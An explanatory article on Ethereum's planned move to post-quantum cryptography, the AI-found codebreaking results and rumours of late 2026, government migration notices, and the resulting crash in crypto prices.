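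On 24 November the Foundation published its researchers' recommendation to use the hash function Keccak-256. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reports that the researchers compared it with Poseidon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and SHA2-256. They wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a safety margin so wide that only completely new methods could overcome it. Ethereum already uses Keccak-256 for addresses and for its record of account balances, so developers would not have to add another hash function.

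The Keccak Team's *News archives 2025* (2025) supports the first reason. Keccak's designers say outsiders have published more papers analysing it than analysing any other unbroken hash function. They have an interest in saying so, but they also admit that Keccak is slower because it uses 24 rounds, which they thought even at the time was more than it needed.

Danga reports that leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak steps a second on the researchers' target hardware. BLAKE3 reaches about 2.2 million on a machine with 16 virtual processors, making it roughly four times as fast if the machines are comparable. In Flock, BLAKE3 is only 2.7 times as fast. The researchers still rejected BLAKE3 because it has only seven rounds and few people have tried to break it.

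Ivezic calculates that checking each validator's signature takes about 160 hashes, or around 374,000 a second for the whole network, before any overhead. At 500,000 hashes a second, Keccak would exceed that requirement by about a third, while BLAKE3 could handle nearly six times the requirement. Keccak is still workable because aggregators can divide the work among many machines, but it will probably require more machines or better hardware. Developers also have to rebuild their designs and measure them again. EIP-8288, for instance, still lists BLAKE2s as the hash function in its tools and BLAKE3 as the likely successor.

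### Can it be ready by the end of 2028?

The Foundation's roadmap from early 2026 spreads the work over several hard forks. They have provisional letters, and Hegotá comes just before the first of them:

| Hard fork | Planned change |
|---|---|
| I* | Register of validators' new keys |
| J* | Cheaper checking of post-quantum signatures |
| L* | Hash-based votes by validators, with leanVM |
| M* | Shared proofs for account signatures, and new data commitments |
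| Later | Completion of the change in all parts of the network |

At the time, the Foundation thought that the network's own upgrades could be finished by 2029 and that moving all the accounts would take years longer. In August, Drake gave preliminary dates of 2027 for finishing leanVM and 2028 for deploying it.

These dates are hard to reconcile with Ethereum's usual pace. Ethereum had five hard forks between September 2022 and December 2025, about ten months apart on average. If the letters run in order, M* is the fifth hard fork after Hegotá and at that pace would come around four years later. To meet the dates, developers would have to combine forks, speed them up or leave other things out.

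On 12 November, Ethlabs, an organisation that works on Ethereum's development, published pqai27, a proposal to make defences against quantum computers and AI the network's main security priority for 2027. Developers would drop or reconsider features they had planned for the Hegotá upgrade. EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) reports that the proposal concentrates on validators and access to accounts. Ethlabs argues that preparing for quantum computers alone would address only part of the danger, because AI could also speed up codebreaking and find weaknesses in software.

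Two days later, the researcher Barnabé Monnot described pqai27 as Ethlabs' own position and said developers had not yet agreed on its place in the 2027 plans, according to EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026).

On 23 November, the Foundation also made the work its top priority, doubled its protocol security team and reportedly set a target of the end of 2028. Two days later, Danga mentioned an internal deadline of 2029 for protecting validators, accounts and rollup data. The two dates may describe the same goal, since "by 2029" can mean before 2029 begins.

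Neither organisation can order a hard fork, because independent teams write the software that runs Ethereum and have to agree on each change and build it. The Keccak choice is also a recommendation.

All of this happened before news outlets reported Aaronson's post about unpublished codebreaking results. Ethlabs and the Foundation were responding to public evidence from the summer and autumn, and to a quantum threat they had already been preparing for.

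The Foundation had warned earlier in the year that rushing out immature cryptography can do more harm than good. The danger is greatest for the proof system, which is new, complicated and essential to the plan. Hash-based signatures are much older and simpler, so a cautious approach would let accounts use them early, at the full price in gas, and add shared proofs once the software has had more testing. The roadmap allows for this by placing cheaper signature checks two or more forks before the shared proofs.

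The value of finishing sooner also depends on which threat comes first. If large quantum computers arrive in the early to mid-2030s, as the Foundation expected, finishing in 2028 instead of 2029 makes little difference. An AI-aided attack could come at any time, so finishing each year earlier reduces the risk, but even the fastest timetable is too slow for Drake's worst case of a break within months.

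### Owners who never switch

Some owners will never switch, because they have died, lost their keys or not heard that they should. The Foundation sees two options for their ether: leaving it for whoever breaks the keys, or freezing it.

The Foundation considers leaving abandoned coins alone more realistic for Ethereum than for Bitcoin. About 5% of all bitcoin, including Nakamoto's coins, is in early types of address and is widely believed to be abandoned. The Foundation puts Ethereum's comparable exposure at closer to 0.1%, which would be about 120,000 ether, worth some $190 million at the price on 3 December. A thief who sold that much would hurt the market but not ruin it.

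But this figure leaves out people who still have their keys but are slow to act. The 1,000 richest accounts alone hold about a sixth of all ether behind exposed keys, and if many of their owners missed the deadline, doing nothing would be far more costly. Freezing that ether would protect it from thieves, but its owners would also lose access to it, at least for a time.

Owners might be able to recover frozen accounts. In March 2024 Buterin described an emergency plan for a sudden quantum attack, in which the network would stop accepting ECDSA signatures and require a different proof from owners. Most wallets generate their private keys by hashing a secret seed, which the owner usually keeps as a list of words. A thief who calculates a private key from a public one still doesn't know the seed, because finding it would require reversing the hash. The owner could use a hash-based proof to show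 knowledge of the seed without revealing it, then attach a new key to the account.

The same method would work against a classical attack, but it would not help owners whose wallets created a private key without a seed. Developers would also need to have the proof system ready before the emergency.

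## What was disclosed from late November 2026, and does it affect wallets?

Between 25 November and 5 December 2026, a computer scientist, two AI companies and several government agencies said that AI had found something new about breaking cryptography. None of them said that these findings weakened ECDSA. Anthropic published one set of findings, which concern lattices and so don't affect the signatures that wallets use today. Anthropic and OpenAI also have findings about cryptography already in use, but they have kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether wallets are at risk.

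### "One or more bombshells"

On 25 November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies the capabilities and limits of quantum computers, published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), a blog post about AI's recent results in mathematics. He expected AI to discover algorithms that "will break currently deployed cryptosystems", and he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI laboratories already had "one or more bombshells in that area". He was much less sure what the bombshells were. He had seen no details, had heard nothing directly from anyone at a laboratory, and worried that the claims had changed as people passed them along.

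Aaronson declined to discuss wallets. He wrote that readers who were mainly worried about their Bitcoin wallet should "go somewhere else for rumors about whether or not ECDSA is broken".

Aaronson did not mention Drake or Buterin in this post, or in the two that followed on 27 and 30 November. Journalists connected the two stories. The crypto news site The Defiant, for instance, listed an article about Drake's bunker mode as related reading under its report on Aaronson. In October, Drake had reasoned from published results, whereas Aaronson was passing on what people had told him about unpublished ones.

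### Why the rumours were believable

The post came at the end of an eventful few days for mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on fluid equations, announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Riemann's original conjecture, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the primes are distributed. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

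On 23 November Anthropic proved that VP and VNP, two families of algebraic problems, are different. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The question is related to P versus NP but simpler, and had been open since the 1970s. It can be stated in terms of two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can quickly calculate the determinant of a very large square. For the permanent, which differs only in its signs, the best known method takes roughly 2^n steps when the square has n rows. The companies proved that no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n.

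If anything, a theorem like this is good news for cryptography, because it shows that a problem is hard. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that it raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. But he had been at 97% until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Computer scientists had used it as a hardness assumption for about 25 years. In October, Rob Hamilton had objected to Drake that AI's breakthroughs left hardness assumptions in general intact. The refutation was an exception, though ECDSA doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

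AI was also finding faster ways to do familiar calculations. On 24 November OpenAI released a paper on the Fourier transform, which phones and computers use constantly to process sound and images. Engineers had relied on the same method since the 1960s, and no faster one was known. It takes about N log N steps for N numbers. OpenAI's method takes roughly N times the square root of log N, by one common way of counting steps, and OpenAI proved that this is essentially the best possible. For a million numbers, the new method is at most about 4.5 times faster, and overheads could cancel that gain.

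None of these results concerns elliptic curves, but they made the rumours more credible by showing that AI could settle algorithmic questions that experts had worked on for decades, sometimes by finding a faster algorithm.

### The factoring rumour

The rumour that spread furthest was about RSA. Aaronson didn't mention factoring in his post of 25 November, and he later said he had only been answering direct questions from commenters on his blog. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), he cited multiple sources for the claim that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers.

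"Polynomial time" means that the work needed to break a key grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. If the power were three, doubling the length of an RSA key would make it just eight times as hard to break, so RSA's security would collapse rather than gradually weaken.

The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reports that Aaronson soon qualified the rumour, and the site had found no public confirmation of such an algorithm as of 25 November. BigGo Finance reports that people identified six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, explained that these papers contain no faster attack. They concern the number field sieve, the best published method for factoring large numbers. Mathematicians' estimates of its running time had relied on unproven assumptions,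 which the papers make unnecessary. The method itself hasn't changed, so RSA keys are as strong as before.

Nobody has established that Google's papers were the source of the rumour, and Aaronson's sources may have been talking about something else. If the papers were the source, somebody turned a proof about a slow method into a rumour about a fast one.

Even a real breakthrough in factoring would not automatically have threatened wallets, because nobody knows how to turn a factoring algorithm into one for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

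On 27 November Aaronson was more precise in *Every call* (2026), an imaginary phone conversation with a writer from a financial newsletter. He tells the caller he has "specific information" that the laboratories will soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical codebreaking, and that it poses no "imminent danger" to any system in use. He has also heard "endless rumors" of other breaks that would be dangerous if they were real, but he has nothing specific on those. He refuses to tell the caller which cryptocurrencies to buy or sell.

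He also says it would take astonishing luck for every current system to survive AI mathematicians unharmed. That judgement is about all the systems together, so it doesn't show that ECDSA in particular is likely to be broken. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance of at least one being broken would be about 88%, but the chance for ECDSA would still be only 10%.

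### A title hidden in a hash

The breakthrough that Aaronson knew about turned out to concern lattices. Anthropic had been sharing it privately during November, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. The people Anthropic briefed included Charles Hoskinson, who co-founded Ethereum and later founded the blockchain Cardano.

Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title on X so that he could later prove he had known about the paper, without giving it away beforehand. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Once the paper came out, anyone could hash the title and check that the result matched his post.

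The title did not stay secret for long. Aaronson recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Michael DeBono used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Fable, to guess plausible titles until one produced the right hash. DeBono didn't need to reverse the hash function, because a hash keeps a title secret only if people can't guess it. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

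A fresh address is safe from this kind of guessing because its public key comes from a random number. Some early Bitcoin users instead made their private keys from memorable phrases, and thieves guessed the phrases and emptied their wallets.

Aaronson wrote about the title on 30 November, the day Anthropic published the work. Since the result endangered nobody in the short term, he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released it as soon as the rumours began. Knodel takes nearly the opposite view, that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Aaronson seems to have the better case for this result, because many people already knew of it and the delay left the public to imagine something worse.

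### What the lattice papers prove

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in equations that are each slightly wrong. With exact equations, such as 3a + 5b = 21 and 2a + b = 7, school algebra gives a = 2 and b = 3. If each right-hand side may be slightly off and there are hundreds of unknowns, the same algebra magnifies the errors until they are too large to recover the answer. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE. It is a lattice problem because finding the secret means finding the grid point nearest to a given position in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

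ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's two lattice standards, use a variant called ModuleLWE, in which the numbers in the equations follow a repeating pattern. The pattern makes keys much shorter, but it also gives an attacker more structure to work with. A middle-sized ML-KEM public key takes about 1.2 kilobytes, while one for FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the pattern, takes about 15.6.

The title that DeBono guessed begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices" and later mentions a class of these patterned lattices. According to Aaronson, an AI model found an algorithm that solves ModuleLWE and the closely related RingLWE in quasi-polynomial time on a quantum computer. Experts hurriedly formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess the findings. Its initial assessment, quoted by Lefkowitz (2026) in *Don't Panic!*, describes module lattices as "the basis of several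 NIST PQC standards".

The algorithm is useless without a large, reliable quantum computer, and nobody has built one. Recht (2026) doubts in *Cryptopocalypse* that anyone will soon, writing that 32 years after Shor's algorithm, engineers have yet to factor any number larger than 15 on a quantum computer.

It would be impractical even on such a machine, because "quasi-polynomial" describes how the work grows as keys get longer, not how much work a particular key takes. Quasi-polynomial growth is a little faster than any fixed power of the key's length but far slower than exponential growth. Here is an invented example, with formulas that have nothing to do with the ones in Anthropic's papers. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/8) steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³:

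| Key size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^2,744 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^8,192 steps | 2^4,096 steps |

The new attack works much better than the old one on very long keys. A theorist would call it a breakthrough because it shows that the problem isn't hard in the way people had assumed. For a key of size 1,024, however, the old attack is still far better.

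### Does it matter at real key sizes?

Anthropic said its algorithm is considerably slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use, according to the Japanese news site AiSeek's *NSA、国家安全保障システム全体で耐量子暗号への即時移行を要請* (2026). Before the papers came out, Aaronson had reached a similar view, that the algorithm's constants (the fixed multipliers that a growth rate leaves out) made it impractical even on a machine that could run Shor's algorithm.

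The result has not yet reduced the concrete security of ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because an older attack is still the best known at these sizes. Claude's July attack on HAWK did reduce that scheme's concrete security. Buterin's October forecast of "serious hits" was about reductions of that kind, so the November papers don't fulfil it.

Aaronson and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same facts. Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography are "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He expected the field to fall back on lattices without the repeating pattern and accept the longer keys. He had wondered since 2022 why standards bodies chose the riskier option. Anthropic said only that it was "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run", as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The company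 advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

The disagreement is partly about how far ahead to look. Aaronson points out that researchers very often improve an algorithm's constants, and a standard may have to last for decades. Knodel warns against treating a weaker hardness assumption as a broken product. Anthropic's advice makes sense for anyone still using RSA or elliptic curves, because a quantum computer that could run the new algorithm would break those older systems first. Switching would therefore not weaken their protection against quantum attacks.

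The company also recommended hybrid systems, which combine a lattice method with an older one so that an attacker has to break both. Aaronson said he saw no imminent danger, partly because, as he understood it, systems using ModuleLWE don't rely on it alone.

The papers don't affect wallets at present, because ECDSA doesn't use lattices. A thief with a quantum computer good enough to run the new algorithm could empty wallets more easily with Shor's algorithm. The papers matter more to people choosing a replacement for ECDSA, but Ethereum's researchers had already settled on hash functions, which the result doesn't affect.

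### Two tones on 2 December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, to make an "immediate transition to post-quantum cryptography". Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies that threaten existing cryptographic systems.

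According to Otto, the NSA told these organisations to list every public-key algorithm they use, update the systems that issue and manage their keys, and decide what to do with equipment that can't receive new software. It also told them to move secure web connections to the newest version of the standard protocol. The deadlines did not change. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

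The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The three agencies said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, though they too asked industry to upgrade quickly. EconoTimes reported both notices in *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

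The two notices are consistent. Replacing the cryptography in a large organisation takes years, so a danger that is still some way off can be a reason to start now. The agencies also ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which leaves open a narrow threat now or a broad one later.

The NSA has another reason for urgency that applies much less to wallets. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists, so encryption has to hold for as long as the secrets matter. A payment signature has to hold only until the network stops accepting signatures of that type. However, a government department can replace its own systems, while Alice has to wait for Ethereum to change its rules.

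Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

On 3 December the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA issued its notice because of private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Otto's article had understandably presented the notice as a response to the lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA are central to the set of algorithms that the NSA wants people to adopt, and doubts about their mathematics would be a poor reason to adopt them faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, also separates the private findings from the lattice papers. He adds that, as far as outsiders can tell, "cracked" is the wrong word for what happened.

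### What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed

On 5 December the two companies confirmed the report in a joint statement, which Anthropic published on its website. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models "in recent months" and had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government, whose 2 December announcement referred to them. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

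They also said that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". So the weaknesses are not programming errors, and the change is that some people now know about them.

The statement leaves out nearly everything a wallet owner would want to know. The companies didn't name an algorithm or say how much security it had lost. They also didn't say whether the two teams found the same weaknesses, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The government notices describe the findings as a concern in addition to quantum computers, which suggests a separate danger but doesn't confirm it. The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether they came before or after Drake's warning.

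The claim has some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) relays comments the NCSC made to the *Financial Times* after a briefing from the NSA. The NCSC said the discovery concerned other algorithms now in use. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technical officer, called the discovery new and "valid" but saw no immediate threat. His judgement carries more weight than a company's description of its own work, though the NCSC learned of the findings through the NSA.

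The companies, which know what the weaknesses are, are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", starting with the most critical. They evidently take the weaknesses seriously enough to bring a large project forward by years, but they probably don't expect attacks within days, since they are still allowing themselves months. Ethereum's fastest official target is the end of 2028, about a year and a half later than theirs.

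Secrecy may not hold for that long. Two rival companies each found weaknesses within a few months, just as they had each proved on the same day that VP and VNP differ. A third laboratory could do the same, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but these measures don't affect models that other people control. The companies cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

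### Could the unnamed cryptography include ECDSA?

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, came closest to linking the secret findings to elliptic curves. On 2 December Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, joined Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle in urging organisations to migrate as soon as possible. Prince wrote that day that the company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". He told people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" could be at risk, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. He also suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

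Prince had information that the public lacks, so his advice deserves attention, but it doesn't identify the weakness. RSA and elliptic curves are the two main systems that post-quantum cryptography replaces, so anyone urging a general migration would name both, whether the weakness was in one, both or a less common system. For the same reason, the NSA's advice doesn't identify the weakness either. Ma's inference that the flaws "likely affect the same older systems PQC is meant to replace" is reasonable, but those systems use several different kinds of mathematics.

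The reassurances don't settle the matter either. If the companies could calculate private keys from exposed public keys with little computation, hundreds of billions of dollars would be open to theft by anyone who learned the method, which would be hard to describe as no immediate threat to the public. But that description would fit a discovery that weakened ECDSA without making theft practical. Drake's guess of about 85 bits falls between these possibilities.

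Lefkowitz, a programmer who has also worked in information security, tells the general public that anyone wondering whether to worry doesn't need to. That advice is sensible for users of phones and browsers, which receive new cryptography automatically. It suits wallet owners less well, because they will have to act once their network offers a replacement, and nobody has told them whether there is a deadline.

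The public record on 6 December was as follows:

| Disclosure | What it affects | Needs a quantum computer? | Published? | Known to touch wallet signatures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's posts, 25 and 27 November | Unspecified results at AI laboratories | Not stated | No | No, he declined to discuss ECDSA |
| Factoring rumour, late November | RSA | No | No, and nobody has confirmed it | No |
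| Google's factoring papers | The proof of how long a known attack on RSA takes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's lattice papers, 30 November | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | Yes | No, wallets don't use lattices |
| US government notices, 2 December | Unnamed cryptography in use | Not stated | Only the warning | Unknown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement, 5 December | The same unnamed cryptography | Not stated | Only its existence | Unknown |

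## How did crypto markets react?

Bitcoin fell from about $84,000 on 7 October, the morning of Drake's warning, to just under $41,000 on 5 December. Fear about cryptography probably caused much of the crash in the first days of December. But bitcoin had already lost more than a quarter of its value by then, mostly in a November slump that came before Aaronson's first post.

Most of the bitcoin prices in this table up to 2 December come from Fortune, which publishes them at about 7 a.m. Eastern time. The others come from news reports, which quoted ether less often than bitcoin.

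| Date | Bitcoin | Ether | Event that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $86,281 | – | OpenAI publishes its October proofs |
| 7 October | $83,759 | – | Drake and Buterin give their warnings |
| 23 October | $81,546 | – | – |
| 30 October | Below $77,000 | About $2,300 | Markets react to a record theft from Binance |
| 2 November | $78,034 | – | – |
| 4 November | About $82,000 | – | – |
| 20 November | $61,322 | – | Alpöge announces the Riemann proof |
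| 1 December | $61,216 | – | – |
| 2 December | $59,818 | – | The NSA issues its notice |
| 3 December | $50,926 (low) | $1,568 (early morning) | Markets react to the notice and to technology companies' support for it |
| 5 December | $40,907 (low) | About $1,280 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement |

### Little reaction in October

On October 7, bitcoin was 2.9% below its price the previous morning (Hostetler, 2026, *Current price of Bitcoin for Oct. 7, 2026*). Drake posted his warning that day, so much of the fall may have come before it, and bitcoin often moves that much. Sixteen days later, the price was only another 2.6% lower (Hostetler, 2026, *Current price of Bitcoin for Oct. 23, 2026*).

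Traders evidently did not expect ECDSA to break within months. If a break would make bitcoin worthless, even a 10% chance of one should lower the price by about 10%. Drake's post was so widely read that most large traders probably saw it.

The first big shock of the autumn was an ordinary theft that did not require breaking wallet cryptography. The National's *Bitcoin slides below $77,000 after Binance hit by biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports that the exchange lost an estimated $6.3 billion in an attack linked to North Korean hackers. A Fortune headline on Hostetler's *Current price of Ethereum for Nov. 4, 2026* says the hackers used LinkedIn and fake job interviews to trick a Binance engineer.

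Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Nearly $1B Liquidated as Bitcoin Slides Below $78,000* that issuers froze more than $3 billion after the theft. The ether price for 30 October in the table is approximate because it comes from a ticker on the same page.

### A quarter of the price gone by 20 November

Bitcoin recovered from the Binance news within days. On 4 November it traded at around $82,000, slightly higher than before the theft. That figure is an estimate based on the 5 December price, which was about half as high. By the morning of 20 November, Bitcoin had lost about a quarter of its 4 November value, and Hostetler's *Current price of Bitcoin for Nov. 20, 2026* gives a price of $61,322.

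Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, attributes the downward trend to the Binance theft. This is a poor explanation on its own because the market recovered in early November, though the theft may have left people more nervous.

Inflation and withdrawals from investment funds are other likely causes of the fall in prices. International Business Times' *Crypto and its Related Stocks Plummet Over AI Cryptography Fears* (2026) links to earlier articles whose web addresses mention an inflation-related sell-off and weakening demand from institutions. A link in the same outlet's *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026) mentions record outflows from a BlackRock fund and a bitcoin price below $60,000. Exchange-traded funds like this one let people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account, and when investors withdraw money, the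 fund generally has to sell bitcoin. Inflation can lower the price by making central banks more likely to raise interest rates, which lets savers earn more without taking any risk.

Web addresses are weak evidence of how much each cause mattered. Some traders may also have been worried about cryptography already, because early in the month Google DeepMind's agents had made old RSA keys easier to attack. But Aaronson didn't publish his post until 25 November, so it can't explain the slump.

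His post didn't have much lasting effect either. Bitcoin was only about $100 lower on 1 December than on 20 November, though it fluctuated in between. *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that it dipped to just under $58,000 on rumours that Anthropic was about to publish research on quantum computing and encryption. It rebounded about a day later, when the lattice papers came out and Anthropic explained that they posed no real-world danger.

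### The crash of 3 December

Bitcoin stood at $59,818 on the morning of Wednesday, 2 December, according to Hostetler's *Current price of Bitcoin for Dec. 2, 2026*. The NSA issued its notice that day. VPNLab's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* (2026) reports that the price was still near $59,500 on Thursday morning. This is presumably European time, which would be late Wednesday or very early Thursday in New York. If so, the notice alone had little effect.

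Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call on Wednesday evening, and Matthew Prince of Cloudflare began posting about the findings that night. Bitcoin fell fast in the hours that followed. The News International's *Bitcoin hit by 5% drop as quantum security fears grow* (2026) reported bitcoin at $56,000 and ether at $1,568 at about 3 a.m. Eastern time. By 7:13 a.m. bitcoin was down 13% and had traded as low as $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024, according to CNBC figures cited in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), which Inquisitr's newsroom produced with AI tools. International Business Times reported that ether was down more than 9% that morning.

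Reports of bitcoin's fall that day range from 8% to 15%, but all give a low of about $51,000. Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears* is near the top of the range, and Grigera Naón's figure of just over 8% is at the bottom. Her figure implies a starting price of around $55,500, so she probably measured from after much of the overnight selling. She still calls it the biggest one-day drop in two years. By late morning bitcoin was back at about $54,000.

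The total value of all cryptocurrencies fell nearly 9% to just under $2 trillion. Before US stock markets opened, shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase were down about 12%, and shares in Strategy, whose main business is holding bitcoin, were down nearly 20%. Strategy's bitcoin, worth more than $60 billion, was now worth less than the company had paid. Shares in IBM, the quantum computer maker IonQ, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose between 6% and 10%. This suggests that the news about cryptography was moving prices, since IonQ would probably have fallen too if investors had been selling risky investments in general.

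### How forced selling magnifies a fall

Many traders buy bitcoin with borrowed money, or use derivatives that have much the same effect. Suppose a trader puts up $6,000, borrows $54,000 and buys one bitcoin for $60,000. If the price falls to $54,000, the bitcoin is worth only as much as the loan, and the trader's own money is gone. To protect the lender, the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin shortly before that point, which is called a forced liquidation. The sale pushes the price down a little, which brings other traders closer to their own limits. A trader who put up $12,000 and borrowed $48,000 would be safe until the price neared $48,000, but enough forced sales by traders who borrowed more can push it there. Each round of selling can set off another without any new information about cryptography.

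The fall on 3 December would have wiped out the first of these traders, and the next fall the second. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $2.2 billion in forced liquidations in the 24 hours to 7:59 a.m. on 3 December. *Bitcoin Slides 15% on Quantum Warnings, Then Recovers $2,000* (Halvorsen, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for that day, perhaps because the count was still rising. By the weekend the 24-hour total had reached $4.48 billion, according to a CoinDesk report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). About $3.66 billion of this came from traders who had bet on rising prices. By comparison, the Binance theft had triggered nearly $1 billion in liquidations.

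These sums are much smaller than the roughly $200 billion that cryptocurrencies lost in value within a day. Most owners never sold, but their coins lost value because other people sold at lower prices. A few billion dollars of sales at a bad moment can therefore reduce the value of everyone's holdings by far more.

### The rumour about quantum computers

On the afternoon of Friday 4 December, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed on X, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had told US intelligence agencies about a proof that P = BQP. P is the set of problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently, and BQP is the corresponding set for quantum computers. If the two were equal, ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

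In theory, that would be terrible for wallets, because ordinary computers would then have an efficient counterpart to Shor's algorithm. But the method, like those in the lattice papers, might still be impractical at real key sizes.

OpenAI denied the claim within hours. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), another AI-assisted report, quotes the OpenAI scientist Dan Roberts as writing on Friday evening, "Can confirm we do not have this result." Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, also denied it and said the rumour shouldn't distract from the government's advice to upgrade. On Saturday Shkreli told a critic that he had reported what he heard in a phone call.

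The clearest sign that investors took the rumour seriously was that shares in the quantum computing companies IonQ, Rigetti Computing and D-Wave Quantum each fell more than 10% after the post. If ordinary computers could do the same work, there would be much less reason to buy a quantum computer. IonQ had risen a day earlier on the NSA's warning, so investors were reacting to a different story on Friday.

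Bitcoin's movements are harder to attribute because it was already falling. International Business Times reported a price of around $43,000 just before noon on Saturday, down more than 15%. If that is a 24-hour change, the price was about $51,000 at noon on Friday, and roughly $10,000 of the fall came between then and the low of $40,907 early on Saturday, a period that included Shkreli's post. But the price kept falling after the denials, which suggests that the rumour was not the only cause.

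The denials also left some uncertainty. Chen wrote that OpenAI was working with other laboratories and the government to share findings responsibly. Shkreli was wrong about the proof, but OpenAI did have undisclosed findings, and traders who stopped believing in P = BQP on Friday night still did not know what they were.

### A small recovery on 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday morning. Bitcoin then rose nearly 8%, from about $41,400 to $44,600, according to CoinDesk, but remained about $15,000 below its Wednesday morning price. Ether was at about $1,300 shortly before noon, down nearly 16% and at its lowest since the end of 2022.

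The companies offered reassurance but also confirmed that the weaknesses were real.

Bitcoin was down about 25% for the week when CoinDesk published its report, and the CoinDesk 20 index of large cryptocurrencies was down about 22%. Before the recovery, EconoTimes reported in *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026) that bitcoin was heading for its worst week in more than six years. Yahoo Finance measured from Tuesday's high and found a fall of about a third, the steepest over seven days since at least June 2022.

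### How much of this was fear of codebreaking?

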